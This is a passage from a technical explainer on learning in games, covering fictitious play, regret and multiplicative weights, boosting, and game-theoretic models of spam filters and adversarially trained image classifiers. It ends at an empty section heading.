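The simplest observation in Aumann and Brandenburger has a mechanical counterpart. We can freeze one model and search for parameters that would improve the other, then reverse the roles. If no improvement exists in either direction, the pair is an equilibrium, regardless of what the models represent about each other. With neural networks, the search can easily miss an improvement, so a failed search is only evidence of an equilibrium.

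Nash's population argument can carry over to adversarial training because its participants could learn without understanding the game. If training settles at a point where each model is a best reply to the other, the result is an equilibrium. But training may not settle, or may stop for some other reason. Much as in Weibull's example of imitation, an attacker model that has stopped producing some kind of attack receives no reward for it and may never rediscover it, even if the defender has since become vulnerable to it.

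The worst-case argument needs the least adjustment, because a strategy's floor doesn't depend on how anyone reasons. We can find the floor of the two-by-two filter by checking two spammer actions, but for a network we have to find the strongest attack that any allowed opponent could make, which is a hard optimisation problem. So engineers usually test a defender against the strongest attacker they have trained. The defender's score in that test is an upper bound on what it can guarantee, since a stronger attacker may exist.

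## Reaching equilibrium by repeated play, 1951 to 2003

Von Neumann and Nash proved that equilibria exist, but their proofs give no practical method for finding one. Around 1950, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began to study players who play the same game repeatedly and adjust to their opponent's past choices. In zero-sum games, even very simple adjustment rules lead to equilibrium, as long as we average each player's choices over the whole history. General-sum games have no comparable guarantee.

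### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed one of the earliest rules in a 1949 RAND report and published it in 1951. In fictitious play, each player acts as if the opponent were drawing its actions from a fixed mixed strategy, and estimates that strategy from the past:

1. In round 1, each player chooses any action.
2. In every later round, each player works out how often the opponent has used each action so far.
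3. Each player then chooses a single action that is a best reply to those frequencies. If several actions tie, a tie-breaking rule picks one.

A player needs to know its own payoffs and the opponent's past actions, but not the opponent's payoffs or reasoning. In the spam game, the filter can add up what each kind of inspection would have caught in all earlier rounds and choose the larger total. The spammer adds up the catch rates that each hiding place would have faced and chooses the smaller total. If both start with words, play goes as follows:

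| Round | Filter's totals (words / links) | Filter inspects | Spammer's totals (words / links) | Spammer uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | words | none | words |
| 2 | 90 / 40 | words | 90 / 20 | links |
| 3 | 110 / 120 | links | 180 / 40 | links |
| 4 | 130 / 200 | links | 220 / 120 | links |
| 5 | 150 / 280 | links | 260 / 200 | links |
| 6 | 170 / 360 | links | 300 / 280 | links |
| 7 | 190 / 440 | links | 340 / 360 | words |

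The filter keeps inspecting links until its two totals tie at 640 in round 12. If players break ties by repeating their last action, the filter returns to words in round 13. Each player keeps switching in response to the other, but each run of the same action lasts longer. The filter's fourth run of links lasts from round 128 to round 177.

The players never stop switching actions, but the frequencies of those actions approach the equilibrium. After 100 rounds, the filter has inspected words 29% of the time and the spammer has used words 54% of the time. After 1,000 rounds, the figures are 37.9% and 53.5%, and the equilibrium values are 36.4% and 54.5%.

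The usual measure of the remaining distance is the duality gap. If ᾱ and β̄ are the two players' average strategies, the gap is

max_i U(i, β̄) − min_j U(ᾱ, j),

where i and j run over single actions. This is the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating alone, so it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. In the spam game it is 3.9 percentage points after 100 rounds and 1.3 points after 1,000.

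Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that players in Brown's version update in turn, unlike in the modern version. The second player therefore already takes the first player's latest action into account.

### Robinson's proof and the speed of convergence

Brown conjectured that the procedure always finds the value of a zero-sum game. Robinson (1951) proved this for both the simultaneous and alternating versions in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*. The proof tracks the difference between the row player's highest running total and the column player's lowest. Dividing this difference by the number of rounds t gives the duality gap, so the proof only needs to show that the difference grows more slowly than t.

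Robinson divides time into blocks of equal length. If every action of both players is a best reply at some moment during a block, each total was recently level with the best one and has had little time to fall behind. The difference at the end of the block is then below a bound that doesn't depend on how long play has lasted. If some action is never a best reply during a block, the players are in effect playing a smaller game without that action. Robinson assumes that the theorem holds for all smaller games and concludes that the difference grows very little during such a block, if the blocks are long enough. After the last block in which every action was a best reply, the difference is therefore at most a fixed amount plus a small amount per round, so for any ε > 0 the gap eventually falls below ε.

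For a game with m rows and n columns, the argument implies that the gap shrinks at least as fast as a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)). In a two-by-two game this is t^(−1/2), which fits the spam game, where ten times as many rounds cut the gap to about a third. In a ten-by-ten game it is t^(−1/18), so halving the bound takes about 262,000 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game, in which case four times as many rounds would always halve the bound.

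The conjecture stood for 55 years, until Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found a game with n actions per player in which the gap can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n). Their example requires ties to be broken unhelpfully throughout the game. With a fixed tie-breaking order, the same game converges at Karlin's rate. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, removed this dependence on tie-breaking with a ten-by-ten game that has no ties after the first round and converges only at the rate t^(−1/3). The game couples three copies of rock-paper-scissors. In one copy alone, the highest running total grows like √t. When play moves between copies, each copy cancels some of the progress made in the others, and the highest total grows like t^(2/3).

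Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that there is no limit to how slow the rate can be. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they constructed a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first round. In the game with 76 actions per player, halving the gap takes about 256 times as many rounds. They developed the construction with ChatGPT and Gemini and checked it in the proof assistant Lean. It is still unknown which properties of a game ensure Karlin's rate, and whether n actions can make convergence as slow as t^(−1/n) without relying on ties.

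These are worst cases, and Daskalakis and Pan's preliminary simulations on games with random payoffs were consistent with Karlin's rate. Even so, they take slow convergence as a reason to doubt that fictitious play explains why people would play equilibrium strategies. Convergence is slow partly because players move in whole rounds. In a continuous-time version, where players adjust at every instant, the gap shrinks like 1/t, according to earlier results surveyed in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026).

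Robinson's theorem also doesn't guarantee that the average strategies settle. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) studies games in which one player has a range of equilibrium strategies. In one example, the row player has two actions and can choose the first with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4 in equilibrium. If that player starts without prior beliefs, its average strategy approaches this range but never converges to a point in it, however the players break ties. The drift is harmless because every strategy in the range is optimal. But since the averages may never settle, the duality gap is a better criterion for when to stop.

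### Regret

A filter that uses fictitious play is predictable, so a spammer who knows the rule can always hide the trick where the filter is not about to look. If it does, the spammer ends up hiding the trick in words about 6/11 of the time, which keeps the filter's two totals nearly level. The filter catches 40% of messages when it inspects links and 20% when it inspects words, or 30.9% on average. Always inspecting links, or always inspecting words, would have caught about 58.2% of the same messages.

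The shortfall of about 27 points is the filter's average regret. In general, a player's regret is how much more it would have earned with the best single action in hindsight, with the opponent's choices left as they were. If the players use mixed strategies α_t and β_t in round t, and U is the payoff to player 1, their average regrets after T rounds are

R₁ = max_i (1/T) Σ U(i, β_t) − (1/T) Σ U(α_t, β_t) and

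R₂ = (1/T) Σ U(α_t, β_t) − min_j (1/T) Σ U(α_t, j).

The link to equilibrium takes only a few lines. Suppose that R₁ is at most a and R₂ is at most b. Expected payoffs are linear in each player's probabilities, so the average of U(i, β_t) over all rounds equals U(i, β̄), and the average of U(α_t, j) equals U(ᾱ, j). When we add the two regrets, the payoff that the players actually received cancels, which leaves

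max_i U(i, β̄) − min_j U(ᾱ, j) = R₁ + R₂ ≤ a + b.

The left side is the duality gap. The payoff U(ᾱ, β̄) lies between the gap's two terms, so neither player can gain more than a + b by deviating alone from the averaged strategies. This makes (ᾱ, β̄) an (a+b)-approximate equilibrium.

Neither player has to know what the other is trying to do, and the two can use different learning rules. The proof requires a zero-sum game, because otherwise the payoffs the players receive would not cancel. It also shows that Robinson's theorem is equivalent to saying that the sum of the two players' average regrets goes to zero when both use fictitious play. If a filter uses fictitious play against a spammer who exploits the rule, the filter's average regret does not go to zero.

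### Multiplicative weights

To keep regret low against every opponent, a player has to randomise and to change its probabilities gradually. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, describe a rule that does both, which they generalised from earlier work by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. It is now usually called multiplicative weights. The player keeps a positive weight for each of its n actions, all equal to 1 at the start, and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. After every round it finds out the loss ℓ(i), between 0 and 1, that each action i would have suffered, and updates

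w(i) ← w(i) · e^(−ηℓ(i)),

where η is a small positive step size. For the filter, the loss is the share of spam it misses. With η = 0.0745 and even odds on both sides, one round lowers the filter's probability of inspecting words only from 0.5 to 0.499.

The regret bound comes from following the sum of the weights, which starts at n.

1. In each round, the update multiplies the sum by the average of e^(−ηℓ(i)) under the player's own probabilities. If the player's expected loss in that round is m, Hoeffding's lemma (a standard inequality for bounded random quantities) puts this factor at no more than e^(−ηm + η²/8).
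2. After T rounds with a total expected loss of M, the sum is therefore at most n · e^(−ηM + η²T/8).
3. The sum is also at least as large as the weight of the best single action. If that action's total loss is L, its weight is e^(−ηL).
4. Taking logarithms gives M − L ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8. The right side is smallest at η = √(8 ln n / T), and dividing by T then gives an average regret of at most √(ln n / (2T)).

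For two actions and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points of the catch rate. Freund and Schapire's analysis gives a looser bound of √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T, which is about 0.038. If the filter and the spammer both use the rule for 1,000 rounds, their averaged strategies form an approximate equilibrium with ε of at most 3.7 percentage points.

The number of rounds that multiplicative weights needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. To guarantee an ε of one point, two players with two actions each need about 13,900 rounds, while two players with a million actions each need about 276,000. Fictitious play has no guarantee of this kind. But multiplicative weights has to store and update a weight for every action, which is impossible when the actions are all the settings of a neural network.

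Freund and Schapire also used the rule to prove the minimax theorem without fixed points or separating lines. They let the learner play against an opponent who sees its probabilities and picks the reply that is worst for the learner in every round. The worst-case loss of the learner's average strategy then exceeds the maximin by at most the regret bound. Since this bound goes to zero as T grows, the maximin and the minimax must be equal.

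### Boosting as a game

Machine learning researchers were already using such a game to train classifiers in the 1990s. Boosting combines many weak rules, each slightly better than a coin toss, into one accurate classifier. In spam filtering, a weak rule might be "messages that mention a prize are spam". Freund and Schapire treat boosting as a zero-sum game between a booster, which chooses a training example, and a weak learner, which chooses a rule. The weak learner scores 1 if its rule classifies the example correctly and 0 otherwise.

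The booster uses multiplicative weights. In each round it gives the weak learner a probability distribution over the examples, and the weak learner returns a rule that is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ under that distribution, for some fixed γ > 0. The booster then lowers the weight of every example that the rule got right, so the next distribution puts more weight on the examples that earlier rules got wrong. After T rounds, the final classifier is the majority vote of the rules.

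The vote works because the booster has low regret. The rules were right with probability at least 1/2 + γ on average over the rounds, and the booster could not have done much better by choosing any single example every time. So on each example, the share of rules that are right is at least 1/2 + γ minus the booster's regret. Once the regret falls below γ, on each training example more than half of the rules are right, and so is the vote. Freund and Schapire set the number of rounds, T, to 4 ln(N)/γ² for N examples. With 1,000 examples and rules that are right 60% of the time, T is about 2,760.

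The minimax theorem shows why such a vote must exist. If for every distribution over examples some rule beats a coin toss by γ, then some distribution over rules beats a coin toss by γ on every example. The final classifier approximates that distribution by voting, so an engineer can deploy the averaged strategy. Zero errors on the training set do not ensure accuracy on new messages, which needs a separate statistical argument. AdaBoost, a refinement of the algorithm, does not require γ to be known in advance.

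### Why general-sum games are harder

In two-player general-sum games, fictitious play converges for some classes, such as potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's gain from changing its action. In 1964, Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, showed that it can fail in a game with only three actions per player. The outcomes are:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
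| **Top** | A | C | B |
| **Centre** | B | A | C |
| **Bottom** | C | B | A |

The row player prefers outcome A to B and B to C, while the column player prefers B to A and A to C. In the only equilibrium, both players choose all three actions with equal probability. But fictitious play keeps cycling around this equilibrium without converging to it. When the outcome is A, the column player eventually switches actions to get B, and the row player then switches to get A back. Play passes through the six cells marked A or B but not those marked C.

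Play in the spam game also cycles, but each run makes up a shrinking share of the history, so the averages settle. In Shapley's game, suppose the row player gets 1 for A, the column player gets 1 for B, and all other payoffs are 0. Once the cycle is established, play stays in each cell about 1.47 times as long as in the one before. Each stay therefore makes up nearly a third of all rounds played by the time it ends, so the averages never settle.

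Such failures can occur even when players' interests partly overlap. In *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, Foster and Young give examples in which players share an interest in coordinating but never manage to do so. They found that players do better in the long run if they gradually forget old actions and occasionally choose at random.

A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustment may depend on both players' current strategies and on its own payoff function, but not on the other player's payoff function. Fictitious play and multiplicative weights are both uncoupled. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proved that no rule in a broad class of uncoupled rules converges to Nash equilibrium in all games, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium. The obstacle for these rules is the missing information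 about the other player's payoffs.

In their two-player example, each player picks a point in a disc and wants to be close to a target. Near the centre, each player's target lies in the same direction as the other player's point but twice as far out, and the only equilibrium has both players at the centre. Suppose player 2 is at some point near the centre. Player 1 can't tell this game from one in which player 2 just wants to be at that point. The equilibrium of that second game puts player 1 at twice player 2's position, so a rule that always finds the equilibrium must take player 1 there. The same is true of player 2. In the original game, each player therefore heads for a point twice as far out as the other player's, and from some starting points nearby they move away from the centre.

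The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that respond only to the current strategies. The example with finitely many actions has three players, so the paper does not settle the case of two players with finite action sets. Exhaustive search can still find equilibria, and some uncoupled rules stay near equilibrium most of the time but repeatedly leave it. The theorem does not apply to zero-sum games because a player who knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that an uncoupled player has exactly the information in Aumann and Brandenburger's simplest condition for equilibrium, and that this information is not enough for play to reach equilibrium.

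Uncoupled learners can reach a weaker goal, correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a known joint distribution and tells each player only its own action, and neither player can gain by disobeying. Suppose the two programs choosing between message formats B and C alternate between (B, B) and (C, C). They earn 1.5 on average, and neither would have earned more by always choosing the same format. The frequencies of the pairs form a correlated equilibrium. But if each program chose independently at the same average frequencies, their formats would differ half the time. They would earn only 0.75 on average, and either could gain by always choosing C. Low regret therefore doesn't guarantee that the averaged strategies form a Nash equilibrium when the game is not zero-sum.

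### When low regret is enough

Even if equilibrium is hard to reach, a learner may not need it. Freund and Schapire give three reasons to learn during play instead of computing a minimax strategy beforehand: the payoffs may be unknown, the game may be too large to solve, and the opponent may not be trying to hurt the learner. In a zero-sum game, a low-regret player earns nearly the value of the game against any opponent and more against a weak one. Against a spammer who always hides the trick in words, a filter using multiplicative weights for 1,000 rounds catches at least 88% of the spam, well above the value of the game.

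This is a strong argument for a system that keeps learning after deployment and is judged by its average result. The filter also needs feedback after each round on how well the inspection it did not choose would have worked, which is realistic only if someone later identifies the missed spam.

A player with low regret can still play poorly, because regret compares its results only with those of a single fixed action. If the spammer strictly alternates between words and links, a filter with no regret may catch only 60%, while one that detected the pattern would catch 85%. Regret also treats the spammer's messages as fixed, even if the spammer would have sent different messages against a different filter.

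A filter can have low average regret and still perform badly for hundreds of rounds. Suppose the spammer uses words for 1,000 rounds and links for the next 1,000, and the filter uses multiplicative weights with the same η throughout. By round 1,000 the filter inspects words almost every time. It then takes more than 800 rounds to shift its weight to links, and for most of that time it catches only about 20% of the spam. Yet its average regret over the 2,000 rounds is only about half a percentage point, because no single kind of inspection would have done well in both halves.

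Freezing the filter at its average strategy after the first 1,000 rounds would be worse. That strategy inspects words about 98% of the time, so a spammer who switched to links would be caught only about 21% of the time, indefinitely. The filter had low regret during training, but the spammer had high regret because it could have done far better by using links. An engineer needs low regret on both sides during training to deploy a fixed filter with a guarantee close to the value of the game.

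## Classifiers that face an attacker, 2004 to 2024

The filter in the spam game has two actions, but a real filter assigns weights to thousands of words, and a spammer can rewrite a message in too many ways to list. Since 2004, machine learning researchers have built games this large, first for spam filters and later for image classifiers. The results depend heavily on what each side wants and on whether the attacker sees the classifier before choosing an attack.

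### The filter and the spammer in 2004

In *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), the classifier chooses a rule that labels every possible message, and the adversary chooses a rule for altering spam. The classifier gains utility from correct labels and loses it from wrong ones. The adversary gains a fixed amount of utility for each spam message that gets through and loses utility for every change it makes.

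If the features are finite in number and value, Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium, but finding it is another matter. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 different messages and therefore 2^1024 classifiers. Dalvi and colleagues give an efficient method only for a special case, in which each change either costs one unit or is impossible. For everything else they follow a sequence of moves:

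1. The filter learns from untouched mail with naive Bayes, a method that gives each word a score and labels a message as spam if the total is high enough.
2. The spammer finds the cheapest changes that bring a message's total below the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than a delivered message is worth.
3. The filter works out, for each incoming message, which spam messages the spammer could have disguised to produce it, and raises its estimate that the message is spam accordingly.

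They tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, with a spammer who could add up to 20 words to each message. Naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The filter designed to anticipate the attack missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, naive Bayes missed 408 spam messages and the filter designed for that attack missed 164. These are close to best-case results, because the filter was given the spammer's exact costs and method.

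When the two sides kept replying to each other, play never settled, and the filter's payoff alternated between two levels. The filter came to treat the words that the spammer added in one round as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them in the next. Once the filter no longer associated those words with spam, the spammer added them again. Each side in this experiment replied only to the latest round, whereas in fictitious play each side replies to the whole history.

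### Prediction games

*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) proposed a model in which both sides choose from a continuous range and neither sees the other's choice. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) corrected the model's theory and tested the model on much more email.

The learner chooses a weight vector w. A message with feature vector x gets the score w·x, and the filter blocks it if the score is positive. The other player, the data generator, stands for all senders of email, honest and dishonest. It starts from the n training messages x₁, …, xₙ and chooses an altered version zᵢ of each. The altered messages represent how email will have changed by the time the filter is in use.

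In the version called Nash logistic regression, the learner and the senders minimise these costs:

C₁(w, z) = Σ c₁ᵢ · log(1 + e^(−yᵢ w·zᵢ)) + (ρ₁/2) · ‖w‖²

C₂(w, z) = Σ c₂ᵢ · log(1 + e^(w·zᵢ)) + (ρ₂/2n) · Σ ‖zᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Here yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and the factors c₁ᵢ and c₂ᵢ measure how much message i matters to each side. The learner's loss increases with scores on the wrong side of zero and with large weights, which tend to overfit the training data. The senders' loss increases with the score of any message, spam or legitimate, because the filter blocks high-scoring messages. It also increases as they change their messages more, since a heavily disguised advertisement sells less. The parameter ρ₂ sets how much a change adds to the senders' loss.

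Like the Challenger's bonus in DUEL, the penalties for large weights and altered messages each depend only on the action of the player who incurs them, so they do not by themselves make the game general-sum in any important way. In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer used this fact for a version in which the senders' loss is the negative of the learner's. If that version has a unique equilibrium, they can find it by solving a single minimax problem.

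The two sides' losses make the conflict only partial. Both want legitimate mail to get a low score. For spam, the learner wants a high score and the sender wants a low one, but not equally strongly. Suppose a spam message already has a score of −3 and easily passes the filter. Lowering the score to −4 reduces the sender's loss by only 0.03 but raises the learner's loss by 0.97. A real sender therefore has little reason to make that change, while a sender whose only aim was to hurt the learner would gain about 32 times as much from it.

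A learner who prepares for the worst case guards against disguises that no spammer would bother with, and gives up accuracy elsewhere. However, if nothing is known about the senders' aims, the worst-case solution still minimizes the largest possible loss. Brückner and Scheffer concede that the Nash solution can be the worse choice against an adversary who is willing to lose money to cause damage.

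### When the equilibrium is unique

In a general-sum game, a learner and a sender who follow different equilibria may both do badly, so Brückner and colleagues looked for conditions that leave only one. An equilibrium exists if each side's loss is smooth and convex, its penalty is strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and its action set is convex and compact. Uniqueness requires three more conditions:

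- The two losses have the same curvature at every score. The logistic losses above satisfy this, because log(1 + e^s) and log(1 + e^(−s)) have the same second derivative.
- The penalties are strong enough. For Nash logistic regression with equal weight on all messages, it is sufficient that ρ₁ρ₂ ≥ 1.
- The two sides weight each message equally, or the cost of changing one message does not depend on changes to the others.

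The proof combines the slopes of both cost functions in one vector. Let p be a pair of actions, and let g(p) list the learner's slopes with respect to its weights and the senders' slopes with respect to their messages, suitably scaled. At an equilibrium p, no player can lower its cost by a small move, so g(p)·(p′ − p) ≥ 0 for every other pair p′. If p′ is also an equilibrium, then g(p′)·(p − p′) ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives

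(g(p) − g(p′))·(p − p′) ≤ 0.

The conditions ensure that this product is positive for any two different pairs, so there can't be two equilibria. The product is positive mainly because the penalties make each player's slope depend more on its own action than on the other's. If senders face only a small penalty for changing messages (a low ρ₂), the learner needs a larger penalty on its weights to compensate.

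The 2009 paper had claimed that the equilibrium is unique without requiring a minimum strength for the penalties. Christian Kanzow found the mistake. The proof split a matrix into two parts, showed that the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, and concluded that the eigenvalues of the sum did too. This does not always hold. For example, the matrices with rows (1, 4), (0, 1) and (1, 0), (4, 1) both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has eigenvalues 6 and −2.

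### Training the equilibrium filter

One of the two training algorithms measures how far a pair of actions is from equilibrium by adding up what the players could save by changing their actions alone. This sum (also weighted) plays the role that the duality gap has in zero-sum games. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any weights and with the original messages.
2. Compute the learner's best reply to the current messages and the senders' best reply to the current weights.
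3. Move both players part of the way towards their best replies. Shorten the step until the total possible saving falls by enough.
4. Repeat until the actions hardly change.

The partial step prevents the kind of cycle that Dalvi and colleagues observed, in which each side jumped all the way to its best reply. The other algorithm takes a trial step along the slopes of the two cost functions, measures the slopes again at the new point, and uses these new slopes for the real step, so it doesn't have to compute best replies. Each round takes little computation, but the algorithm often needs several thousand rounds.

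Brückner and colleagues ran both algorithms from random starting points. Every run reached the same equilibrium when the condition on ρ₁ρ₂ held, and even when the product was as low as a quarter of the bound. At an eighth or a sixteenth of the bound, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

### The email experiments

Brückner and colleagues used four chronologically ordered email collections of 75,496 to 169,612 messages each. Three covered about three to seven years, and the fourth, TREC 2007, covered about three months. They trained the filters on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part of each collection. They scored the filters by F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks).

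In a partly artificial test, the senders either left their messages alone or altered them as the equilibrium prescribes. The F-measures for ordinary and Nash logistic regression were:

| Collection | Unaltered: ordinary | Unaltered: Nash | Altered: ordinary | Altered: Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Email provider** | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| **Mailing lists** | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
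| **Private** | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| **TREC 2007** | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter loses some accuracy when nobody attacks and gains some under attack. On the email provider's messages it loses more than it gains, so it is worth using there only if altered messages are common. The test also favours the Nash filter, because the attack is the one the filter was trained against.

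The more informative test used real email from later years. Brückner and colleagues divided the later messages of each collection into 20 consecutive parts and compared the filters on each part, which gave 80 comparisons per pair of methods. The baselines were logistic regression, two versions of the support vector machine (a standard linear classifier chosen to leave a wide margin between the classes), and a worst-case filter designed for a spammer who could delete any 25 words from a message. The Nash version of the support vector machine was significantly better than the ordinary one in 65 comparisons and worse in 2. It was better than logistic regression in 71 and worse in 2, and better than the worst-case filter in 57 and worse in 3.

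On TREC 2007 the methods performed almost equally well, probably because email changed little in such a short time. On the other datasets, the game-theoretic methods had the largest advantage with a few hundred training messages, and it shrank as the training set grew. They also took up to 150 times as long to train as the ordinary methods.

These results show that the equilibrium filters performed better on changing email, but they do not show that spammers were playing the equilibrium. Email also changes for reasons unrelated to filters, such as new products and new topics, and a filter that tolerates altered messages should perform better on those changes too. The researchers also could not estimate ρ₂, the penalty for changing a message, from the data, because it had almost no effect on the F-measure for the newest messages available before deployment. It did affect the F-measure for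 later messages.

The model's predictions about the senders are more convincing. Its cost functions allow changes to legitimate mail, but at the Nash logistic regression equilibrium on the email provider's data, the modeled senders added or deleted fewer than 2 words per legitimate message and about 54 per spam message. Legitimate senders already have low scores, so they have little reason to change anything.

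In one of the 2009 experiments, the two sides' costs differed more sharply. The email provider had to store every message it did not identify as spam, at a cost proportional to the file size, while the spammer lost a fixed amount for each blocked message. At almost every setting, the Nash filter traded off storage against delivered legitimate mail better than all the other methods. With equal costs, it had no advantage over the version with directly opposed losses.

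### When the attacker sees the filter

All of this assumes that the senders don't know the filter's weights. In practice, a spammer can open an account with the email provider, send test messages and see which ones arrive. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) therefore lets the learner move first and the senders reply after seeing w. In a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, equilibrium, the leader chooses the action that gives it the best outcome, given that the follower will make a best reply. If the follower has several best replies, the paper's definition assumes it chooses the one that is worst for the leader.

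A small example shows how this differs from a Nash equilibrium. A filter can be strict or moderate, and a spammer can send plain messages or disguise them. The filter's payoff comes first:

| | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Moderate** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |

A strict filter lets through only disguised messages. A moderate filter also lets through some plain ones, and in that case the spammer loses more in sales by disguising messages than it gains. The filter's payoff is one point higher when it is strict, whatever the spammer does. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (Strict, Disguised), where the filter's payoff is 2.

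If the spammer sees the filter's choice before acting, the filter should be moderate. The spammer then sends plain messages and the filter gets 3. The filter can do better by announcing a mixture. If it is strict with probability 0.49, the spammer still prefers plain messages, which yield 0.51 on average against 0.49 for disguised ones, and the filter averages 3.49. Raising the probability toward one half brings the filter's average arbitrarily close to 3.5, but at exactly one half the spammer is indifferent and might choose the disguise.

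The gain depends on the spammer seeing the filter's choice and on the filter sticking to it. Once the spammer sends plain messages, the filter could raise its payoff to 4 by being strict, and a spammer who expected that would go back to disguises. Letting the spammer see the choice can also hurt the filter, as it does in the original spam game if the filter must show a single choice of inspection.

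In the email model, moving first can't raise the learner's cost above its cost at the Nash equilibrium. The senders have exactly one best reply, in terms of features, to any w, so a learner that announced the Nash weights would get the Nash outcome, and other weights might lower its cost. This compares costs in the model, not accuracy on future email.

Nested optimisation problems like this one are generally hard to solve. Brückner and Scheffer simplify theirs by working out the senders' reply, which moves each message along w. If the senders' loss is the score and all messages have equal weight, their best reply is zᵢ = xᵢ − w/ρ₂, which lowers every score by ‖w‖²/ρ₂. Doubling w doubles the original scores but quadruples this reduction. A learner who moves first takes this into account, while at a Nash equilibrium the learner treats the altered messages as fixed.

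In tests on the same four collections, the leader-follower filter with logistic loss beat the Nash filter in 16 comparisons and lost in 14. The order of moves made little difference on this email, and the filter's assumption about the senders' aims mattered much more. A leader-follower filter that assumed the senders wanted to maximise its loss was significantly worse than the logistic version in 48 comparisons and better in 9. This is stronger evidence against the worst-case assumption than the 2012 comparison, because here both filters moved first.

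### Images altered to cause errors

An attacker can often make a neural network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that a person would not notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the task of preventing this as

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ contains the network's weights, x is an image with the correct label y, L is the loss, and S is the set of allowed changes, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a small amount ε. The expected value is over images and labels. Training a network on this objective is called adversarial training.

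The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker picks δ for each image after seeing θ. This makes the problem a zero-sum leader-follower game with the network as leader, rather than a simultaneous game. A solution is the network that does best in the worst case, but it need not belong to a Nash equilibrium. In the spam game, for example, the filter's safest single action is not part of any equilibrium.

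Each training step begins by approximating the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a point near the image, the attack repeatedly changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, and moves back into the allowed set whenever it steps outside. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images. The loss is not concave in δ, so PGD may miss the best attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients would do much better.

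Their best network for handwritten digits was more than 89% accurate under the strongest attacks they tested. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 46%. These figures are again only upper bounds on the networks' worst-case accuracy.

The attacker in this formula maximises the loss, which does not always cause an error. Suppose one change makes the network give 40% to the correct class and 30% to each of two others, while another makes it give 45% to the correct class, 50% to a wrong one and 5% to the third. The usual loss, −ln of the probability of the correct class, is 0.92 for the first change and 0.80 for the second. An attacker that maximises the loss therefore chooses the first change, and the network still classifies correctly, although the second would have caused an error. Robey and colleagues argued in 2023 that this mismatch removes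 the guarantee adversarial training is supposed to give. In their version, the attacker maximises the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one, while the network minimises its usual loss, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Networks trained this way were about as robust as those from standard adversarial training.

### Alternating best replies

Balcan and colleagues proved in 2023 that training may never converge if it alternates between fully training the network against a fixed attack and computing the best attack on the resulting network. This can happen even for a linear classifier in a game that has a robust pure equilibrium.

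A game with two features shows why. The strong feature has a value of 1 and the weak one 0.2, measured in the direction of the correct label, and the attacker can shift each value by up to 0.5. The classifier gives each feature a weight between −1 and 1 to make the weighted sum as large as possible. It misclassifies an image if the sum is negative. It always gives the strong feature a weight of 1, and the attacker always lowers that feature's value to 0.5.

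The weak feature causes the trouble. Without an attack, its best weight is 1. The attacker then lowers the feature to −0.3, so the classifier switches the weight to −1. The attacker replies by raising the feature to 0.7, which brings the sum to 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, and the classifier gets every image wrong. The classifier then switches the weight back to 1, and the cycle starts again.

At the equilibrium, the attacker lowers the weak feature to 0 and the classifier ignores it, which leaves a sum of 0.5 and no errors. A learner that takes small steps and recomputes the attack after each one also ends up near this point, because the attack pushes the weight towards 0 from both sides. The example is therefore evidence against computing a complete best reply to a fixed attack, but weaker evidence against the step-by-step training that Mądry and colleagues use.

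### Equilibrium with a fixed classifier

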